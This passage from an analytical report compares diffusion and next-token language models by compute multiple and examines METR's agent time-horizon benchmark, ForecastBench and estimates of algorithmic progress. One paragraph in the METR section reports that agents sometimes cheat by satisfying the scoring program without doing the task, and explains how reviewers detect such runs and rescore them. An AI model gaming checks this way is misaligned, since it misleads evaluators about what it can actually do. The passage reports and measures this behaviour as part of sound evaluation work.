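A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the forecaster could not have seen any of this in the data. Farmer and Lafond's error formula requires more than three past changes, and the forecaster had only one.

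### What brought the multiple down to three

Wang and colleagues made three changes, and they differ in how much they show about diffusion.

The first change was to the scoring. The usual bound averages over random orders of filling in the text, but in practice a masked model first fills in the token it is most confident about. Wang and colleagues calculated the exact loss for that order, which cut the multiple from 17.8 to 12.8 without changing the models.

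The second change was to the design. A block diffusion model divides the text into blocks, writes the blocks from left to right, and uses diffusion only within each block. This brought the multiple down to 9.6 with blocks of 32 tokens. Splitting the network into one part that reads the finished text and another that fills in the current block brought it down to 7.8.

The third step was to shrink the blocks from 32 tokens to 4, which brought the multiple to 3.0. On a log scale, this step accounts for more than half of the total fall from 17.8. It also gives up much of what makes diffusion attractive, because a model with blocks of 4 can write at most four tokens at a time. With blocks of one token it would be a next-token model, so the multiple fell partly because the diffusion model became more like the models it was being compared with.

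Small blocks can still be a sensible choice. Wang and colleagues point out that a next-token model leaves much of a graphics processor idle while the processor waits for data from memory. Writing a block of tokens at once uses that spare capacity, but larger blocks add little speed once the processor is fully occupied. On a server that handles 32 requests together, blocks of about 8 tokens are enough to reach that point.

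### Better methods or more computation

A compute multiple can fall because researchers find better methods or because everyone trains larger models. To separate the two, suppose that each approach follows

error = A·C^(−α)

where C is training computation, A is a constant that sets the error at a given budget, and α is the scaling exponent. In these studies the error is the loss.

If both approaches have the same α, setting their errors equal gives

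compute multiple = (A of challenger / A of incumbent)^(1/α)

C has dropped out, so the multiple is the same at every budget. If α is 0.06, which is close to the measured values, and the challenger's A is 18 percent higher, the multiple is about 16. If a laboratory trains both models with 10,000 times more computation, both improve, but the challenger's loss is still 18 percent higher and the multiple is still about 16. Only a better method can reduce the multiple. One that cut the challenger's loss by 10 percent at every budget would lower it to 2.8.

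The multiple is also sensitive to small changes in the loss. With α = 0.06, a 1 percent change in the loss changes the multiple by about 18 percent. A small difference in scoring, data or tuning can therefore look like a year of progress.

Now suppose the challenger starts with the same multiple of 16 but has an α of 0.08. Its error falls faster as computation grows, so scale alone closes the gap. The increase in computation needed to draw level is

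16^(α of incumbent / (α of challenger − α of incumbent))

which is 16³, or 4,096 times. If both developers quadruple their computation every year, the multiple falls to 4 after three years and to 1 after six, although nobody has improved either method. With an α of 0.07, drawing level would take about 17 million times more computation, or 12 years at the same pace.

The studies suggest that diffusion and next-token models improve at nearly the same rate. Gulrajani and Hashimoto found that the slopes for the two approaches were "almost exactly the same". The exponents that von Rütte and colleagues read off Nie and colleagues' plots slightly favor next-token models (0.0633, against 0.0615 for masked diffusion). Wang and colleagues' exponents slightly favor diffusion (0.0659 for exactly scored masked diffusion, against 0.0618 for next-token models).

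Even if that last difference is real, it is too small to matter. If extended, the two curves would cross at roughly 10^37 FLOP, but they were fitted to data from at most 10^20 FLOP. None of the block designs crosses before about 10^30 FLOP. For any realistic amount of computation, diffusion will catch up on this measure only if researchers keep finding better methods.

Uniform diffusion seems to be catching up with masked diffusion as computation increases. Von Rütte and colleagues found that its loss was 3.2 percent higher than that of masked diffusion at 10^18 FLOP, but only 1.7 percent higher at 10^21. If the gap keeps narrowing by half a percentage point for each tenfold increase in computation, it will close between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Someone who compared the two only at small scale would have had good reason to drop uniform diffusion.

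The power law also leaves out the possibility that each approach has a floor below which its loss cannot fall, however much computation it gets. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a higher floor for diffusion than for next-token models, which would leave a permanent gap. Von Rütte and colleagues expect a lower one, which would let diffusion overtake at very large scale. Both claims are uncertain. The higher floor comes from losses measured with the bound, so part of it may come from the scoring method. Wang and colleagues note that von Rütte's own fits put the floor at about zero within the range they tested, and their own computing budgets were too small to determine it.

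### Gains that appear only at scale

Next-token models went through a similar contest. Before transformers, the leading language models were recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a summary of what they have read. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that recurrent networks predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers but fell behind on later ones, so a test on short passages would have missed most of the transformer's advantage.

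The size of the training run mattered too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a modern transformer with an LSTM, the standard recurrent network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss of 2.5. (Both figures are adjusted for an estimated floor.) The transformer's lead therefore grew nearly fourfold at the lower loss, as happens when the challenger has the larger α.

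Other improvements help equally at every size. The same experiments compared Adam, the usual method for adjusting a network's connections during training, with an older method, and Adam's advantage did not seem to depend on scale. A researcher with a small budget can measure this kind of improvement reliably, but will underrate a new design like the transformer. Without spending much, the researcher can tell which kind a challenger is by testing it at two or three budgets and checking whether the multiple changes.

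### Measuring diffusion on its own terms

All of these multiples are for cases where fresh text is plentiful and only training computation matters. Diffusion does better when either condition fails.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 next-token models on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens, with up to 800 passes over the same text. The next-token models had lower loss at small compute budgets. As training continued, they began to memorise the text, and their loss on new text rose. The diffusion models kept improving and eventually overtook them. With 100 million tokens, the best next-token model was trained for 50 passes and the best diffusion model for 500.

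They describe the value of repeated text with a formula from earlier work:

effective data = U·[1 + R·(1 − exp(−(E − 1)/R))]

U is the amount of unique text, E is the number of passes over it, and R measures how slowly repetition loses its value. R is about 15 for next-token models and about 500 for diffusion models. After 100 passes, a next-token model has learned as much as it would from one pass over 16 times as much unique text, and a diffusion model has learned as much as it would from one pass over 91 times as much.

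The researchers' explanation is that hiding different tokens on each pass gives the diffusion model a new prediction task. When they added variations to the text used to train next-token models, the results supported this explanation. The results also suggest that such variations could help next-token models narrow the gap with diffusion models.

This result matters most where data is scarce, as in robotics and healthcare. It matters less for general language models today, because 100 million tokens is a tiny amount of text, and diffusion needs more computation to overtake next-token models when more text is available. The result could become more relevant if developers run out of new public text, which will happen by 2028 according to a projection cited in the paper.

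Speed is the more familiar argument for diffusion. Nie and colleagues' masked model matched a next-token model of the same size on a test of chatbot answers while writing 1.4 times as fast, although it had needed 16 times as much training. Sahoo and colleagues compared text quality at different speeds. Next-token models wrote the best text and were the best choice below 200 tokens a second. At higher speeds, the best choice was uniform diffusion or Eso-LM, which had the worst compute multiples in the study. Someone who chose among kinds of diffusion by compute multiple would therefore have rejected the two most useful for fast generation.

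Developers make larger claims for more recent models. According to Wang and colleagues, developers of open diffusion models report that their models generate text about 2.5 times as fast as next-token models at similar accuracy, and Inception Labs, which sells a diffusion model, reports up to ten times as fast.

A third use is filling in missing text. A diffusion model can use the words on both sides of a gap, while an ordinary next-token model can use only those before it. Gulrajani and Hashimoto showed that Plaid could fill in the middle of a passage without special training, but they gave only a few samples and no score. Nie and colleagues tested a related weakness of next-token models, which often learn a fact in one direction and cannot recall it in the other. Their 1.1-billion-parameter masked model avoided this failure, while next-token models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters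 did not. Developers can also train a next-token model to fill gaps by moving the missing part to the end of the passage, so diffusion's advantage for filling gaps is mostly convenience.

### Can a challenger always find a favourable metric?

A researcher who tries enough metrics will eventually find one on which the challenger leads. If one such lead counts as promise, every challenger will pass. Sahoo and colleagues' larger experiment shows how easily this can happen. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and tested them on seven tasks. The next-token model won six, some by a wide margin. On the seventh, a set of school mathematics problems, uniform diffusion scored 65.8 percent and the next-token model scored 62.9 percent. The paper's abstract mentions the mathematics result but not the other six.

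The people choosing the metric may also have a stake in it. Volodymyr Kuleshov, a senior author on the October 2026 study, co-wrote the papers that introduced the exact score, block diffusion and the split network. Together, these three produced the study's lower multiples.

A metric is arguably legitimate if users had a reason to care about it before anyone knew which approach it would favour. Speed passes this test because people pay for faster answers, and writing one token at a time was a known weakness of next-token models before diffusion models could compete with them. The case for repeated training is less clear, because researchers turned to it after diffusion had done badly on fresh text, though some fields do lack data. The exact score has some independent support. Wang and colleagues used it instead of the bound to choose answers in eight multiple-choice tests, and average accuracy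 rose by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points.

Favourable metrics also have to go into the same calculation as unfavourable ones. Suppose a diffusion model takes 7.8 times as much computation to train as a next-token model of equal quality, but only 0.4 times as much to write each token. If the next-token model takes 1 unit of computation to train and S units to run over its lifetime, its total is 1 + S, and the diffusion model's total for the same use is 7.8 + 0.4·S. The diffusion model therefore takes less computation overall if running the next-token model would take more than about 11 times as much computation as training it. A popular chatbot could pass that point, but a research model that few people run would not.

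Even this calculation may be too favorable to diffusion. The exact score assumes the model fills in one token at a time, but diffusion gains speed by filling in several at once, which can lower quality. The 7.8 and the 2.5 may therefore not both hold for the same model in use. A fair comparison would measure the loss, or accuracy on real tasks, at the speed the developer intends to offer.

### The position in late 2026

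Next-token models still learn more from fresh text for the same computation, and they are also becoming more efficient. In the newest study, even the most favourable diffusion design needs three times as much computation to match a next-token model, and the gap does not appear to narrow with scale. When Wang and colleagues tripled their largest budget to 3×10^20 FLOP, the difference in loss between the next-token model and two block designs was within 2 percent of what the fitted curves predicted. Von Rütte and colleagues trained a uniform diffusion model with 10^22 FLOP, but compared it only with a published trend for next-token models trained on other data. No one yet knows how the two approaches compare at the scale of today's leading models.

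Developers have nevertheless built diffusion models with as many as 100 billion parameters, and nearly all the large ones now work in blocks of 4 to 32 tokens. Some also reuse next-token models. Nemotron-TwoTower, for example, adds diffusion to one that has already been trained, which avoids much of the training compute that the compute multiple measures. If this continues, diffusion may spread as a faster way of generating text within systems that still learn much of their language by predicting the next token.

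## Software tasks graded by length

A language model's loss measures how well it predicts text, but not whether it can do someone's job. In a job, the incumbent is the skilled professional, and the challenger is an AI agent, a language model with tools for running programs and searching the web. Early agents failed at almost every full-size project, so counting finished projects didn't show how fast they were improving. Researchers could measure that improvement by testing agents on parts of the job.

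### Why whole projects hide progress

Suppose a software project needs 20 steps in a row, and one failed step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right half the time will finish about 0.0001 percent of such projects. A later version that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will still finish only about 1 percent. In what testers call a floor effect, both versions would probably score zero on a test of 50 projects, although the later one is much better.

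The table follows an imaginary agent whose failure rate per step halves every year.

| Year | Success per step | 20-step projects finished | Steps in a row it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.0001% | 1 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.3% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 87.5% | 7% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 94% | 28% | 11 |
| 4 | 97% | 53% | 22 |
| 5 | 98% | 73% | 44 |

Someone counting finished projects would see almost nothing in the first year and a large jump between the second and the fourth, even though the agent improved at the same pace throughout. The last column roughly doubles every year from the start. Measuring it requires tasks of many lengths, including some short enough for a weak agent to finish.

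Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made a broader version of this argument in 2023. Other researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which small language models lacked and larger ones suddenly had. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts their argument that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. A model's probability of reasoning correctly can rise smoothly while its score for fully correct answers stays flat and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted the results with continuous measures, they found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some real jumps could exist.

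The strongest reply came from Du and colleagues in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They tested partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. They scored the models by accuracy, by the probability given to the correct answer, and by the Brier score, which squares the difference between a model's probabilities and the truth. All three measures began to improve only after the model's training loss fell below a threshold.

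On those exams, partial credit would have given a forecaster no earlier warning. The loss fell throughout, but a falling loss doesn't show where the threshold is. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that training runs with different random starting points can split into two groups, so an average that changes gradually may hide sudden jumps in individual runs. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that a challenger isn't improving, and finer scoring will only sometimes show whether it is.

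### Timing the tasks on people

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues assembled 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. One three-second task asks which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run much faster.

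To get these times, METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 21 tasks it relied on researchers' estimates instead. Agents then attempted each task about eight times. Each attempt counted as a success or a failure, and tasks with a graded score required roughly human performance to pass.

For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to success against task length:

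p = σ(β·(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability and equals one half when x is zero. So p is 50 percent when t = h, and METR calls h the agent's 50 percent time horizon. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.86, the agent succeeds on 80 percent of 12-minute tasks and 20 percent of five-hour tasks.

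The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Kwa and colleagues use the same all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised, but they include very short tasks, so weak models can still score above zero. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. On a test made up only of hour-long tasks, it would have scored the same as a model with a two-minute horizon or one with no ability at all.

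### What the level and the trend implied in early 2025

An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models in early 2025, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Its horizon for 80 percent success was about ten minutes. Judged by its level, it could not match a professional on a project lasting a day, let alone a month.

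But horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. That is k = 1.22, nearly twice the fastest rate in Magee's data, although the length of a task is not a measure of output per dollar. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated the trend to tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours, and their central estimate for reaching that horizon was mid-2029. The overtaking formula gives the same date. Professionals hardly get faster from year to year, so the incumbent's k is about zero, and closing the 200-fold gap between 50 minutes and 167 hours takes ln(200)/1.22, or 4.3 years.

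Kwa and colleagues also noticed that recent models were improving faster. If the trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, the month-long horizon could arrive in 2027 or even late 2026. They had little confidence in that trend because it rested on only seven models.

The next table compares later measurements with two forecasts that start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One uses the long-run doubling time of 207 days, and the other uses the 143 days that Kwa and colleagues found for models released in 2024. The measurements come from METR (2026), except the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

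| Model | Released | Measured horizon, minutes (95% interval) | 207-day forecast | 143-day forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 (32–106) | start | start |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 (74–201) | 71 | 77 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 (117–480) | 104 | 133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 (170–729) | 150 | 225 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 720 (320–4,000) | 191 | 321 |

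The long-run trend was far closer than assuming the level would not change, but every measurement was still well above the 207-day forecast. The faster trend did better but was also too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above what the long-run trend implied. By early March the estimate had already reached 12 hours, and she called her forecasts for software much too conservative.

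Part of the apparent acceleration comes from a change of tasks. In January 2026 METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The older GPT-4 models scored lower on the new set, and GPT-5 scored 55 percent higher. But the change doesn't account for all of the acceleration, because Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 289 minutes on the original tasks, about twice what the long-run trend implied.

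Going from a 12-hour horizon to a month-long one takes 3.8 doublings. Agents would get there in April 2028 if the horizon doubles every 207 days, or in January 2027 if it doubles every 89 days, the rate METR measured for models since 2024. Starting from the bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the slower rate still gives December 2028. The paper's central date of mid-2029 now looks late, at least for METR's kind of task.

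METR's later measurements are harder to turn into a rate. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, some abilities were still improving exponentially.

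### Where the measurement weakens

The 16-hour limit exists because METR has few very long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those. When an agent solves some of the hardest tasks available, the curve is poorly constrained at the long end. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

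The essay *How to game the METR plot* claims that the curve almost guarantees a continuing trend, because solving one more task is enough to raise the horizon. It adds that METR tends to test models it already expects to advance the frontier. This is a fair criticism of any single new point near the top of the range, where a handful of tasks decide the result, but it doesn't explain the growth from two seconds to an hour well, because METR has many more tasks in that range.

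The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for an AI model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, so some of the rapid growth up to early 2025 may have come from crossing this easier range. All the models in the table already had horizons beyond it.

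Errors in the human times matter more for the level than for the rate. Only about half of the attempts on METR's longer tasks succeeded, and METR ignored the failures when it averaged the times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all tasks alike shifts the trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length could make the doubling time wrong too, for example if METR's strongest testers worked on its hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check for this.

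Results can also depend on how METR scores cheating, in which an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. METR looks for suspicious runs with keyword searches and language models, then has several people review them and decide whether to change the score. Suppose an agent passes 60 percent of four-hour tasks, and reviewers decide that it cheated in a quarter of the passes. Counting those as failures lowers its success rate to 45 percent. With β still at 0.86, its horizon drops from 6.4 hours to 3.2, a loss of about one doubling. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, a change in the scoring rules would alter the measured rate of improvement as well as the level.

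Horizons are much shorter when the agent has to be more reliable. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were a quarter to a sixth as long as 50 percent ones, though they grew at nearly the same pace, doubling every 204 days. If every step carried the same risk of failure, as in the imaginary 20-step project, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third as long as the 50 percent one. The real gap is wider because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. On tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore not help with many of its failures.

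### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. Real projects seldom do, and they often depend on other people or change along the way. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 such kinds of "messiness" and found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but were improving at a similar pace on both. In later work, METR found that agents scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on the checking program.

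A task's measured length also depends heavily on which professional is timed. When METR tested agents on changes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents' results matched what the contractors' times predicted, so a one-hour horizon may mean only 3 to 12 minutes of work for someone who already knows the code. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark is almost useless for judging automation because its tasks are unrealistic and its sample of testers is small and biased. That goes too far as a claim about the rate of improvement, which held up in the checks on messiness and human times, but it is a serious objection to reading a horizon as hours of an experienced employee's work.

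OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

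In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those projections implied.

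OpenAI's success rates suggest that the pace depends heavily on the reliability required. Fitting METR's type of curve to the middle of each length band gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The fit is very rough, because it uses only two success rates for each month and the 80 percent horizons are far shorter than the tasks those rates cover. If the fit is right, the length of task that agents at OpenAI could complete half the time grew much faster than the length they could complete 80 percent of the time, whereas on METR's tests the two grew together. The 50 percent trend would then have badly misled an employer who needed dependable work.

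Models are further behind on work that needs judgement. For METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. As Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. There is little reason to assume that a rate of improvement measured on checkable tasks applies to the rest of a researcher's job.

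### Forecasting world events

ForecastBench is a second case in which people are the incumbent. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, asks language models for the probabilities of future events and scores their answers once the outcomes are known. It compares the models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute uses a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty, and lower scores are better.

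In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate the gap would close in 15 months. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. A later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, gave a date of November 2026, with separate projections of June for questions generated from statistical data and August for questions from prediction markets.

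The results came close to that schedule. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI systems matched superforecasters on the data questions in May 2026. By July, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above them on market questions. The AI company Lightning Rod reported that month that superforecasters still ranked first across all questions, but the institute could not statistically distinguish several systems from them.

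Finding no statistically significant difference from superforecasters is a weaker result than measuring a tie. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind system, so the data were compatible with either equal accuracy or a remaining human lead. A noisier test would have made the systems indistinguishable from superforecasters even sooner. Cassi's entry searches for news and combines several models, so its score reflects more than progress in the underlying language models.

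The human forecasts in the comparison are also out of date. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with those of models that answered different questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares the models with superforecasters' past performance rather than their current performance. The institute accepts that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

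## How to track the rate of a young AI approach

Several of the AI forecasts discussed so far relied on measurements not designed for comparing rates. The early rate for diffusion models came from two papers that used different kinds of diffusion and different budgets, and the patent ranking of AI methods was not based on any measure of performance. Anyone who wants to know whether a young approach is gaining on an established one can avoid many of these problems by starting to record results while the young approach is still weak and keeping the conditions the same from year to year.

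### Before the first measurement

The record should begin by stating the job that both approaches do and the metric for judging them, so that nobody can pick a favourable metric after seeing the results.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, is a good example to follow. As Gundlach explains in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), contestants train a small language model on eight graphics processors until its loss on a given dataset falls to 3.28, and the fastest run holds the record. The dataset, the target and the approximate size of the model stay the same, so a faster run has to come from better methods or software.

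The metric also has to move long before the challenger succeeds. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a language model's score on a test as

score = σ(a·(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, a sets how quickly scores rise, and σ is the S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons. With a = 1, a gain of one unit raises the score from 50 to 73 percent in the middle of the curve, but only from 1.8 to 4.7 percent near the bottom, which is the floor effect that hid the progress of early AI agents. The researcher should therefore choose tests on which the challenger already gets a middling score, or a continuous measure such as loss, and add harder tests before it nears the top.

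Ho and colleagues put 38 tests on a single scale, so a long record can continue after models score near the maximum on the easy tests. However, they include only models with scores on at least four tests, so a new approach must be tested on that many before it can be placed on the scale.

It also helps to decide in advance what result would count against the challenger, with a number and a date. Ho and colleagues tried a rule that detects a speedup in AI progress when the later trend is at least twice as steep as the earlier one. In simulations with no speedup, the rule gave a false positive 38 percent of the time on average. On real data, the trend after early 2024 was 1.95 times as steep as before, which fell just short of the threshold but could have been called a speedup by someone who hadn't fixed one.

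### Each year's measurements

Each year the researcher trains both approaches on the same text at the same computing budgets and converts the difference in results into a compute multiple. The comparison needs several budgets because some methods help more at large scale and others work only at one size. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of its winning tricks are unlikely to carry over to larger models. A multiple that stays about the same at three budgets, each ten times the last, is much safer to extrapolate than one measured at a single budget.

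Multiplying the gains that separate papers report, instead of training a model with all the improvements, can overstate the total gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, multiplying the gains from individual improvements predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM at small scale. The complete model was only 7.9 times as efficient, presumably because some of the improvements fix the same weaknesses.

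For a young approach, computation is a fairer measure than time. The speedrun started from highly optimised software, and nearly all the time contestants have saved came from needing less computation. Everything else made training only about 1.1 times faster. A challenger's software will usually be much less polished, so measuring time would penalise the approach for engineering that nobody has done yet.

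The incumbent needs to be tuned as carefully as the challenger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a study that found a very small difference between Adam and stochastic gradient descent, an older training method, on transformers when the settings were right. Researchers had long thought the older method was inherently worse. An inventor who spends months tuning a challenger and then runs the incumbent on default settings can also make the incumbent look worse than it is. Giving both the same number of trial runs is a simple safeguard.

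The researcher should also retrain the incumbent every year with its latest methods, while keeping one old version as a fixed reference. Comparing the challenger with the old version shows how much it has improved, and comparing it with the current one shows whether the gap is closing.

The record should include failed attempts too. The speedrun logs only record-setting runs, so readers can't tell from it how many attempts each gain took. The best result tends to improve as the number of attempts grows, even if the approach itself doesn't improve. If results vary randomly around a fixed average, the best of 10 will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. If a field grew from 10 groups to 100, its best reported result would therefore clearly improve even if its typical result stayed the same.

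To judge how long a rate of improvement can last, the researcher also has to count the people, papers and computation devoted to the young approach since it began. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes the many difficulties of choosing such measures. Paper counts leave out unpublished work in companies, headcounts leave out computing power, and a few wasteful runs can make up most of a computation total. A researcher who tracks all three can check whether a conclusion depends on which one is used.

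### How fast the incumbent is improving

A challenger to the transformer has to catch an incumbent that needs much less computation each year for the same result. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate of how much less. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose makers had reported how well they predicted standard texts, and fitted

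loss = A·exp(−a·t)/N^α + B·exp(−b·t)/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and t is the year. The two exponential terms capture progress that greater size and more text don't explain. Training computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so the computation needed falls at a yearly rate of a/α + b/β. Ho and colleagues found that it halves about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months, which is a nearly threefold gain each year.

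The 2025 study by Ho, Denain and colleagues used test scores instead of loss. For models from one family, which share a training method, capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computation. They treated the height of that line, b, as a measure of how good the method is. If s is the slope and b rises by Δb in a year, the saving in computation is

gain per year = exp(Δb / s)

For leading models, Δb was 0.297 and s was 0.168, which gives about a sixfold gain. Counting only the models with the best methods at each date raised the gain to ninefold.

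Other studies have measured slightly different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated how fast the computation needed to run a model has fallen, using the prices of open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least training computation yet used to reach each level of capability. Anson Ho, who led the two studies discussed before these, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and offered a personal guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50.

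| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Small models, with data and size fixed, 2019–2026 | 1.6 times |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Typical large budgets, compared with an LSTM, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | about 3 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a model, not training it | about 3 times |
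| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Test scores of leading models | 6 times |
| Epoch AI | All training, including later refinement | 10 times (a guess) |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

### Why the estimates differ

MIRI's figure is so high partly because catching up is easier than leading. A later developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, called the teacher, in a process known as distillation. DistilBERT, an early example given by Epoch AI, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities for 3 percent of the training computation. Estimates of training computation usually leave out the teacher's, so some of the apparent progress comes from reusing an earlier training run. A challenger that learns from an incumbent's output would also look better unless the researcher adds the teacher's computation to the challenger's total. Distillation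 can't be the whole explanation, though, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

Better training data explains another part. Gundlach's 1.6 times is for a fixed dataset, and it rises to about 2.2 when he adds a rough allowance for better data and better use of it. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Patel and Han, compares the effects of newer model designs and newer datasets. On what the essay calls a naive interpretation, most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better data engineering. Gundlach thinks much of the gain came from how developers used the data, since GPT-2's makers probably repeated a small dataset about ten times. This matters less for a challenger than it might seem, because better data often helps both sides and then leaves the gap between them unchanged.

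Some of the spread is statistical. In the 2025 formula, the slope s is a divisor inside an exponential, so small errors in it have large effects. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate s for only three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. LLaMA 2 gave a slope of 0.20 and a gain of 4 times a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gave 0.12 and 20 times. MIRI's result depends on how one combines the trends for different capability levels. A subjectively weighted average gives 60 times a year, and the median gives 16. Simple comparisons between pairs of models can be far less reliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training computation, which works out to a gain of 244 million times a year.

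A different weakness of the 2024 estimate is that it assumes every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that relaxing this assumption could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower.

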